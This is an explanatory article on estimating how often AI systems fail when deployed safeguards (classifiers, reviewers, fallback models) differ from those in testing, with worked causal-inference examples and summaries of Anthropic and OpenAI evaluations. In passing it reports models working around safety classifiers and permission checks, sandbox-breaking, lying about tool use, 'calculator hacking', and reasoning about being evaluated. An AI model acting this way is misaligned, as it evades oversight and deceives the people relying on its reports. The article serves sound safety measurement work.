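# Estimating how often an AI system will fail in deployment when its safeguards differ from those in testing

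## Why does a failure rate measured under one set of safeguards not carry over to another?

Developers usually estimate how often an AI system will fail by running it on a set of requests before release and dividing the number of bad outcomes by the number of requests. The resulting rate depends on everything running during the test, including the model and any safeguards such as filters, human reviewers and backup models. Companies often change those safeguards between the test and the release, and keep changing them afterwards. Using the rate under the old safeguards to estimate the rate under the new ones is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if someone set a condition differently.

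The AI company Anthropic sells one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, under the names Claude Fable and Claude Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to anybody and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's safeguards as more permissive than Fable's, mainly in those two fields. Comparing Fable with Mythos is therefore a comparison between two sets of safeguards, rather than between a model with safeguards and one without.

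Fable's safeguards mostly work by diverting requests to other models. Automatic filters called classifiers sort requests by risk, and a less capable model usually answers the ones they flag. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity queries go to the older model Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to Opus 5. A Fable user may therefore get answers from up to three models, in proportions that depend on what they ask.

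The clearest absolute figure for how often safeguards trigger a fallback is for the earlier Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data in which more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Later, in August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifiers, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% as a result. For the current version, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. These are relative changes, so without a base rate for Fable 5.1, nobody outside Anthropic can convert them into a trigger rate for Fable 5.2.

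The gap between the twin models' scores depends heavily on the test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents, Anthropic lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a gap of only 0.7 points. The gap was wider for the previous version on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, gives 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, both with their production safeguards running. The developer who blogs as paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes that 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's table has no Fable scores for the cybersecurity benchmarks. It lists Mythos 5.2 at 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a test of finding already published software vulnerabilities again, but a member of the public using Fable should not expect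 that result. Anthropic stated in the system card for Fable 5, the technical report accompanying its release, that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because Opus 4.8 answers them.

These are all capability scores, but misbehaviour rates also differ between configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 specifies in each section which configuration the company tested. The standard safety evaluations, on harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias, ran on Mythos 5.1, but the general public got Fable 5.1. We can't assume Fable simply fails less often by some fixed amount, since a safeguard can move failures elsewhere or create new kinds. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it adds on its own chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests, which a test without those instructions would not show. While monitoring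 its staff's own use, it also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and a test without classifiers could not have revealed the classifier workarounds. According to paddo, citing the same card, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model, so testers who attacked only the stronger model would have missed them all.

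### The terms

A *failure* is an outcome that the evaluator has defined as unacceptable, scored 1 if it occurs and 0 if not. The evaluator has to choose this definition first, because the same safeguard can raise one failure rate and lower another. Fable 5.1, which has stricter classifiers than Mythos 5.1, left 44.2% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks unsolved, compared with 39.1% for Mythos 5.1, so the stricter classifiers increased this kind of failure. They are meant to reduce another kind, in which the system gives real help to an attacker.

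A *safeguard* is anything outside the model that can change the outcome of a request, such as a filter, a reviewer or a switch to another model. The *safeguard policy* is the rule, possibly random, that decides which requests get which safeguard. The August update to Fable 5 left the model unchanged but changed the policy, so that fewer biology questions went to the fallback. Kelly points out that teams using Anthropic's coding tools receive this kind of change automatically and do not control it. If a team had measured its failure rate the week before the update, that rate would apply to a system it no longer runs.

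The *source data* are the evaluation or pilot records used to estimate the failure rate. The *target deployment* is the traffic and safeguard policy the estimate is for.

The remaining terms come from causal inference, and *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for language models. $X$ is what the records contain about a request, $A$ is the choice the system made, and $Y$ is the outcome. For a safeguard, $A=1$ if the request got it and $A=0$ if not. The *potential outcome* $Y(a)$ is what would happen to a given request if the safeguard were set to $a$. Every request has two potential outcomes, $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$, and the log holds at most one. If a reviewer checked an answer and stopped it, the log contains $Y(1)=0$, meaning no damage. $Y(0)$ is whether the answer would have done damage unchecked, which the log can't show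 because the answer never went out unchecked.

An *estimand* is the exact quantity to be estimated, stated before any method is chosen. With a single safeguard, the natural estimands are averages over the target's requests: $E[Y(0)]$ is the failure rate with the safeguard off everywhere, and $E[Y(1)]$ is the rate with it on everywhere. Writing the estimand down makes clear which requests a claim covers. For example, the claim at Fable 5's launch that it performs effectively like Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which were more than 95% of the total, covers only the unflagged sessions. It does not imply that Fable's overall failure rate is within a few percent of Mythos's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier would flag 5% of requests, and that a model without safeguards fails on 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1%, and the flagged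 requests contribute more than nine tenths of that. Designers put safeguards where they expect failures, so a small share of requests can account for most of the failures.

*Confounding* means that a factor affects both whether a safeguard was applied and whether a failure would occur. It is almost unavoidable with safeguards, because people who have any idea which requests are dangerous will assign reviewers to those requests rather than at random.

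### A pilot with 100,000 requests

An invented example shows how much confounding can distort an estimate. A company pilots an AI system on 100,000 requests. Before any review, each request is labeled as routine or risky, which gives 80,000 routine requests and 20,000 risky ones. Human reviewers then check some of the answers before they reach the user. Because their time is limited, the reviewers focus on the risky requests, checking the answers to 80% of them and to only 10% of the routine ones. The log records each request's label and whether its answer was reviewed.

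| Kind of request | Review | Requests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | no | 72,000 | 720 | 1% |
| Routine | yes | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Risky | no | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| Risky | yes | 16,000 | 320 | 2% |
| All | no | 76,000 | 1,120 | 1.47% |
| All | yes | 24,000 | 360 | 1.50% |

Review halves the failure rate on routine requests and cuts it to a fifth on risky ones. But a manager who looks only at the bottom two rows sees a failure rate of 1.47% without review and 1.50% with it. Review costs money and appears useless, perhaps even slightly harmful, so the manager might well drop it and plan for a failure rate of about 1.5%.

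With no review anywhere, the actual rate would be 2.8%. Routine requests make up four fifths of the traffic and fail at 1%, while risky ones fail at 10%, so the average is $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$. With review throughout, it is $0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 0.8\%$. Review therefore prevents 2,000 failures per 100,000 requests, none of which appear in the raw comparison. This calculation assumes that, within each kind, the reviewed and unreviewed requests were alike, which needs a defence in any real case.

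The reason is in the weights. Write $r_a(x)$ for the average of $Y(a)$ among requests of kind $x$. The raw comparison computes

$$\sum_x P(x \mid A=a)\, r_a(x),$$

while the estimand is

$$\sum_x P(x)\, r_a(x).$$

The two sums use the same failure rates but average them over different mixes of requests. Risky requests make up 20% of the traffic, about 5% of the unreviewed pile, and two thirds of the reviewed pile. The manager is therefore comparing easier requests without review to harder requests with it, and in this example the effects of difficulty and review happen to cancel almost exactly.

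A larger pilot would not correct the estimate. With 76,000 unreviewed requests, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw rate already runs from about 1.39% to 1.56%, well below 2.8%, and more data would only narrow it around the wrong number. Frauen and colleagues similarly note that when automated judges favour long answers, more judged examples make the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

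The raw comparison becomes more misleading as reviewers get better at choosing which requests to review. Suppose they pick out 95% of the risky requests for review instead of 80%, with everything else unchanged. The pilot's overall failure rate falls from 1.48% to 1.24%. But the raw rate without review drops to 1.12%, because hardly any risky requests remain in that group, and the raw rate with review rises to 1.56%. A team that judged its reviewers by this comparison would penalise them for choosing better. If the company had chosen its 24,000 reviews at random, both groups would have had the same mix of requests, and the raw rates would have been 2.8% without review and 0.8% with it, give or take chance. But the pilot would have had more failures, 2.32% overall, because reviewers would have spent most of their time on routine requests.

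Logs from real AI systems can mislead in the same way. Frauen and colleagues describe this problem for routers, which send each query to one of several models. If a router sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs. Fable's fallback is also a router, but it sends the queries that look dangerous to a weaker model, and published results for Fable 5 are easy to misread in the same way. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark for AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8.

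Diversion may not have lowered the pass rate on the diverted tasks by exactly 5.2 points, because the classifiers chose those tasks and they may not have been as hard as the rest. There is weak evidence that they were easier, since Opus 4.8 running alone passed 15.8% of the whole benchmark, compared with the 17.6% pass rate on the diverted part. If they were easier, Fable 5 would have passed more than 22.8% of them without diversion, and diversion lowered the pass rate by more than 5.2 points. But Fable 5 may have done some of the work on those tasks before the handover, and a difference of under two points could be chance. Fable 5's own result on the diverted tasks would settle the question, but that is the potential outcome that the safeguard prevented.

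Fable 5's composite score on the same benchmark was 22.0%. If that is a plain average over tasks, the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of tasks, whereas fallbacks occurred in under 5% of ordinary sessions. Tasks and sessions are different units, so the two shares are not strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to treat the composite as the rate an ordinary user would see. The article's objections are that a score without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot reach, and that the classifiers keep changing. Both are fair objections to using one number to estimate two different quantities, but the score without the classifiers is still useful for estimating what the model could do for someone who gets past them.

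### Removing, adding and replacing a safeguard

The question "What will the failure rate be under other safeguards?" can mean several things, and answering each version requires different missing information. For example, the pilot had 1,480 failures in total, a rate of 1.48%. That rate is the correct forecast only if the traffic and the reviewing habits both stay the same.

Removing review would not affect the 76,000 requests that had none. The records don't show what would have happened without review to the 24,000 requests that reviewers checked. Those requests had 360 failures with review and would have had 1,680 without it, bringing the total for all requests to 2,800. Someone who has records from Fable and wants to know how the model would behave under the looser safeguards of Mythos faces the same problem. They have the least evidence about the requests that matter most, because a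 good safeguard leaves few dangerous requests alone. In the pilot, everything the company knows about risky requests without review comes from 4,000 cases.

If the company instead adds review everywhere, the 24,000 checked requests stay as they are, and it needs to know how the other 76,000 would have fared with a reviewer. Those 76,000 had 1,120 failures and would have had 440 with review, bringing the total for all 100,000 requests to 800. Readers of Anthropic's safety evaluations of Mythos 5.1 are in a similar position, because they have results from the more permissive configuration but want to know about the stricter one that most people use. The question is harder if the company wants to add a filter that did not exist during the pilot. The log then contains no outcomes under that filter, and reweighting the old records cannot supply them. Someone has to run the filter or use evidence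 about it from elsewhere.

Replacing one policy with another is the commonest case in practice and contains the other two. Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of requests of kind $x$ that the new policy sends to review. If within each kind the choice is random, the failure rate under the new policy is

$$R(\pi) = \sum_x P(x)\,\big[\pi(x)\, r_1(x) + (1-\pi(x))\, r_0(x)\big].$$

Removing review means setting $\pi(x)=0$ for every kind of request, and adding it everywhere means setting $\pi(x)=1$. The policies that a company with a limited budget might consider all lie between these two. Suppose the company keeps its 24,000 reviews but gives one to every risky request and uses the remaining 4,000 on routine ones. Failures then fall from 1,480 to 1,180. Comparing 1.47% with 1.50% could not reveal this improvement.

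The formula covers a new rule for assigning an old safeguard, but often the safeguard itself changes too. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's scores on flagged biology and cybersecurity material resembled those of Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2, by contrast, sends flagged biology queries to Opus 5. The selection of requests, their treatment and the underlying model then all differ, so old records are much less useful.

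Risk prediction in medicine has the same problem. A doctor predicts a patient's chance of a heart attack over the next ten years, and some patients then start a drug that lowers it, most often those with the highest predicted risk. Ten years later, researchers count heart attacks among treated and untreated patients together. They cannot tell from that count how high the risk would have been without the drug, and an accurate prediction of untreated risk can look too high. Statisticians working on medicine, lending and criminal justice developed most of the methods for dealing with this problem. Applying those methods to AI safeguards relies on an analogy, but AI evaluators have an advantage because a company can run a stored request through the system again, while nobody can return a patient to the day of the prediction.

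## Can one simply rerun the model with the new safeguards?

A developer can rerun the model to count many failures, provided it has stored the requests and can tell from an answer alone whether the system failed. It puts the same requests through the system with the new safeguards and counts the failures. Regenerating a model's response, or a safeguard's decision, on stored inputs is called *replay*. In the invented pilot, the company could have the model answer the 24,000 reviewed requests again, leave the reviewers out and grade the new answers. It would not need to know how the reviewers had picked their cases.

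Saving each answer before the reviewer or filter acts on it would be better still, because it preserves exactly what the user would have received without that safeguard. A regenerated answer may fail where the original did not, because language models choose their words partly at random. These differences average out over thousands of requests, as long as the model version, instructions and settings match the ones in use.

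Neither technique helps when a safeguard's behavior can only be observed on live traffic. For that, developers use *shadow mode*, in which the safeguard makes a decision on each live request and the system records the decision without acting on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with A/B testing, in which some users get the new version. Shadow mode takes few resources and exposes nobody to the safeguard's mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran Anthropic's newer misuse filters this way on production traffic. The filters flagged 0.05% of it, compared with a reported 0.38% for the previous system. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a guard that Uber puts around its customer-facing agents. They first ran it on real traffic without blocking anything, and added the legitimate requests it had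 not allowed for to its list of permitted ones. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway where administrators can try a draft rule on current usage before they switch it on.

Shadow mode mostly finds false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs of fabricated content in an AI agent's output, such as repeated boilerplate. On its first day in shadow mode, the monitor wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. This is good evidence that it won't raise many false alarms, but almost no evidence that it would catch a real fabrication, since it caught none. Anthropic's 0.05% has the same limit, because a flag rate only measures how often a filter would interrupt people. How many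 harmful answers the filter lets through has to be measured separately.

### What happens after the answer

Replay can detect failures that are visible in the output, such as an insult, an invented fact or usable instructions for a crime. It can't detect harm that depends on what a user or a tool does next. If a model gives bad medical advice, replay can show how often the advice is bad but not how often a patient follows it. If an agent sends a command to delete files, the damage depends on what the files were and whether they were backed up.

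Safeguards change what users do next. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the question, give up or try another product. Shadow mode doesn't capture this, because the conversation continues as if the filter were not there. If the filter would have stopped the second message, its recorded decisions on the third and fourth apply to messages the user might never have sent. A developer who replays single responses is therefore estimating the probability that the next response fails, given the conversation so far, and not the probability that a whole conversation ends badly.

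Some companies test their models with simulated users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for its customer-service agents. One program plays customers who react to what the agent writes, and made-up tool results replace the bank's real systems so that tests don't trigger real actions, such as reissuing a card. Across four released versions of one agent, failure scores in simulation correlated strongly with scores in production, though four versions is a small sample. The team uses simulation to decide which candidates deserve a live test, not to forecast the failure rate, and leaves small or ambiguous differences to the live test. In a live A/B test, one model that the team picked after more than 16,000 simulated conversations raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage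 points. But the simulation does not run the bank's back-end software, so an agent could pass and still fail in production because a real system behaved differently.

### Why multiplying two test results goes wrong

Suppose a developer has tested the system's parts but has not replayed the whole system. They know how often the model produces harmful output and how often the filter misses it, but multiplying these two rates may not give the whole system's failure rate.

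Suppose 1% of requests, or 10,000 in a million, produce harmful outputs, and the filter catches 99% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The developer tests the filter on a collection of harmful outputs in which 90% are easy. The filter misses $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 4.9\%$ of the collection, so the developer expects 490 harmful outputs to escape per million requests. But in real traffic only 80% of the harmful outputs are easy, so the filter misses $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 8.8\%$ of them, and 880 escape per million requests.

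Nobody measured anything wrongly. The general formula is

$$P(\text{escape}) = P(\text{harmful}) \sum_k q_k\, m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the filter's miss rate on harmful outputs of kind $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of that kind among the harmful outputs that the deployed model produces. The test collection gave the right $m_k$ and the wrong $q_k$. This is the weighting mistake from the pilot again, in a place where no reviewer chose anything.

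The mistake gets worse when the model improves. Suppose further training removes every easy harmful output and leaves the hard ones, so the model's harmful rate drops from 1% to 0.2%. The filter now misses 40% of the remaining harmful outputs, so 0.08% of traffic still gets past it, only slightly less than before. Multiplying 0.2% by the old miss rate of 4.9% would predict about 0.01%, an eighth of the true rate.

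The same problem arises when filters are stacked. Suppose two filters each miss 8.8% of harmful outputs in the traffic above. If their misses were unrelated, about 0.8% would get past both. But both filters do worse on the same kind of output. Even if their misses are independent within each kind, $0.8 \times 0.01^2 + 0.2 \times 0.4^2 \approx 3.2\%$ get past both, about four times as many.

A guard can be much better at catching some kinds of bad messages than others. Pal and colleagues built a benchmark for Uber's guard in which the messages it should block are split almost evenly between attacks and requests outside the agent's job. A general-purpose language model, given only a short description of the agent, caught 92.6% of the attacks and 57.3% of the out-of-scope requests, so it wrongly approved 25.0% overall. That figure depends on the even split. If nine tenths of the bad messages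 were attacks, the same model would wrongly approve about 11%, and if nine tenths were out of scope, about 39%. When Pal and colleagues gave the guard a refined list of permitted requests, it caught about 97% of attacks and 93.5% of out-of-scope requests. Its overall error rate then depended much less on the mix, which makes it easier to forecast.

The safest fix is for the developer to replay a representative sample of traffic through the model and filter together and count the harmful answers that get through, instead of multiplying their separate failure rates. If these answers are too rare to count, the developer needs special sampling methods, the filter's miss rate for each kind of output, and an estimate of each kind's share of the target traffic.

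### Systems that switch to another model

For a system like Fable, which diverts flagged requests to a weaker model, the calculation needs a second failure rate. Let $d(x)=1$ if the classifier flags request $x$ and 0 if not. Let $m(x)$ be the main model's failure rate on that request and $f(x)$ the fallback model's. Then

$$R = P(d=0)\,E[m(X) \mid d=0] + P(d=1)\,E[f(X) \mid d=1].$$

The system's failure rate depends on how often the main model fails on the requests it keeps and how often the fallback fails on the requests it receives, so the two models' overall test scores aren't enough to calculate it. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 5% of requests, and the main model fails on 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Suppose the flagged requests go to a fallback that would fail on 4% of flagged requests and 0.2% of the others. The system then fails on $0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times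 4\% \approx 0.3\%$ of requests. Mixing the models' overall failure rates, about 1.1% and 0.39%, in a 95 to 5 ratio would give 1.06%, more than three times too high. This shortcut underestimated failures in the filter example and overestimates them here, so a developer can't correct for it with a rule of thumb.

The second term also depends on where people use the system. In its own apps, Anthropic switched a flagged Fable 5 request to the latest Opus model and told the user. In the API, the default was to block the request and return a reason, though developers could choose automatic fallback or write their own. If the request is blocked, $f(x)$ is zero when failure means harmful help and one when failure means an unfinished task. If a developer's own code retries the request, $f(x)$ depends on the model the developer picked. The same model and classifier therefore have different failure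 rates in different setups, and Anthropic can replay only the setups it controls.

When a developer loosens a classifier without changing anything else, most of the formula cancels. Only the requests that the old classifier flagged and the new one releases get different treatment, so the failure rate changes by

$$P(\text{released})\; E[m(X) - f(X) \mid \text{released}].$$

Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards was roughly such a change. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and research that could serve both medicine and weapons. To forecast the effect on a failure rate, one would run the old and new classifiers on stored biology requests, then have both the main model and the fallback model answer the requests that the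 two classifiers judged differently. Anthropic published the drop in fallbacks but not how the main model performed on the requests that no longer fell back.

### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI has tested how well replay forecasts failure rates in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied it to successive versions of GPT-5, then the company's main model series, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Their method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps.

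1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the *prefix*) and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in a setting as close to production as possible.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, old or new, and use its rate in the simulated responses as the forecast.
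5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out conversations from business accounts, OpenAI staff, the programming interface and the coding agent Codex, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool. A GPT-5 model graded the last response in each conversation.

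The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, but some were made after its release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. Forecasts for earlier versions were retrospective.

The team compared the method with two others. The first used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used this set in its safety reports, but it covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories. The second assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

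Simulation usually predicted correctly whether the real rate would rise or fall. Among the nine shared categories over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, simulation was right in 84% of the cases with changes that large. The comparison with Challenging Prompts slightly overstates simulation's advantage. Three of that method's six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt in the set, so the method predicted no change and the study scored that as wrong. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

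The predicted rates were also generally close to the real ones. Over 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between them was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every version, so any method that reflects these differences will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

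The following rates for GPT-5.4 are failures per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
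| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The registered main hypothesis was that simulation would beat the previous model's rates, and the data did not support it. For each category, with $K$ failures in $N$ sampled responses, the team scored a forecast $p$ by

$$-\tfrac{1}{N}\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

which is lower the more probable the forecast made the observed count. Simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the one-sided test gave p = 0.66. This score gives most weight to common failures, so two categories dominate the result. Simulation was far off on fabricated facts, where the old rate was nearly right, and almost exact on lying about tools, where the old rate was far off. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured simulation. I would not read the test as proof that simulation is useless, but a developer who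 had simply copied the old numbers would have done about as well overall.

Against Challenging Prompts, simulation scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in how they had calculated the rival forecasts. Correcting it made Challenging Prompts stronger and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047.

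Simulation predicted better than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It is reasonable to want a forecast that does well on big changes, because they matter most. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and a method that predicts no change is bound to look bad on cases selected for having changed.

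The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Simulation also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, when the rate actually rose. This is awkward for the study because calculator hacking is also its best example of finding a new problem. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, two versions before the one whose rate was underestimated, and the automated search of simulated responses would have found it before GPT-5.1's release.

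The search of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new misbehaviour. In about 700,000 responses, a behaviour that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 should appear about 20 times, and the chance that it appears fewer than 10 times is at most 0.5%. New misbehaviour above that rate is therefore unlikely if the search always detects a behaviour that appears at least 10 times, which the team assumed but did not prove.

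### Where the errors came from

Two things can go wrong in this kind of forecast. The simulated setting may differ from production, or users may bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated them with an extra run. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own traffic, and $r(5.4)$ for the real rate. Then

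$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the error from the prefixes, since only the conversations differ. The second is the error from the environment, since only the setting differs. The two errors can partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the simulated setting had matched production perfectly, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from the production system, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging for replay, since engineers can repair a test setup more easily than they can predict what users will ask. It is also a warning about replaying new safeguards, because safeguards are part of the environment, and a mismatch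 there severely distorted some rates even though the model was exactly the same.

### Whether the model can tell, and what to do about tools

Models can often recognise handwritten tests and may behave differently in them, a further weakness that replay mostly avoids. The team asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation came from real use or from an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the cases in every conventional test suite. The team also searched the models' written reasoning for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how people oversee the model. It occurred in 0.12% of production conversations and in 62% to 76% of the cases in alignment tests. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test occurred in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of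 alignment tests. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

Rerunning the model is harder when it uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model the real tools could also cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tool results, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of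 the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

A simulation can fool a judge and still give the wrong failure rate, but there is some direct evidence about the rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were roughly within the error bars of the real ones. The test used only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, which an ordinary company's logs may not include.

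### Replay without private data

Outside evaluators don't have a company's logs, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models. The estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were also correct about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

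Errors are much larger for agents than for chat, which the average doesn't show. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors in six categories, which mostly concern tools and long tasks, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are very short, and 3% are only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which some of the graders rely on. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error on the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

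### A deliberate change of safeguards

None of these results tests a forecast of what happens when a company deliberately changes its safeguards. In OpenAI's study, the change was to the model. In the WildChat comparison, Sheahan and Carroll note that they measured the simulated and real rates with the same full set of safety systems. That was the right choice for their question, but a good forecast there doesn't show how well the method would predict the effect of a new filter or a different fallback.

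Weak evidence suggests that such changes matter. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more during a single model's time in use than from one model to the next. During those months, OpenAI adjusted its system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation) and other parts of the product. The researchers can't separate the effects of those adjustments from those of changes in what users asked.

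A direct test of replay would keep the model fixed. The company would replay recent traffic under a new filter, publish the expected failure rate, then turn the filter on and run the same graders on the new traffic. It would be better to turn the filter on for a random share of users, so that changes in traffic over the same weeks could not distort the comparison. There is a theorem about combining a small experiment of this kind with replay.

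Even a perfect simulation of the new filter would start from conversations that took place under the old one. Suppose the old filter ended a conversation at the first suspicious message, so the log stops there. Replay can show how the model would answer that message with the filter off, but not what the user would have asked next. Those missing messages are the ones a company most needs if it plans to loosen the filter. If it plans to tighten the filter instead, the log contains many later messages that users would never have reached with the new filter.

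## Which assumptions let logged data reveal the rate under other safeguards?

Logs from real use record what users did after they got an answer, which replay can't produce. If a pilot applied a safeguard to some requests and not to others, the log has real outcomes with and without it, including harm that came several steps later. A developer can use these outcomes to estimate the failure rate under a different safeguard policy, but only by making three assumptions about the log. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) states the assumptions for medical risk models, and the assumptions carry over to AI safeguards by analogy.

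*Consistency* means that the outcome recorded under a safeguard setting equals the potential outcome under that same setting. In symbols, if $A=a$, then $Y=Y(a)$.

*Conditional exchangeability* means that among requests with the same recorded features, knowing which ones got the safeguard doesn't help predict their potential outcomes. In symbols, $Y(a) \perp A \mid X$, where $\perp$ means "is independent of".

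*Positivity* means that every kind of request $x$ in the target had some chance of appearing in the source data under the setting of interest $a$, that is, $P(A=a \mid X=x) > 0$.

A causal diagram shows what exchangeability rules out. Each arrow stands for a direct influence.

```
X (features) ─────────────► Y (failure)
     │                          ▲
     └────► A (safeguard) ──────┘
```

The two arrows out of $X$ represent confounding, and comparing only requests with the same $X$ removes it. Exchangeability holds if nothing outside $X$ influences both $A$ and $Y$. If reviewers also reacted to an unlogged factor that made failure more likely, the diagram would need another variable with arrows to both $A$ and $Y$.

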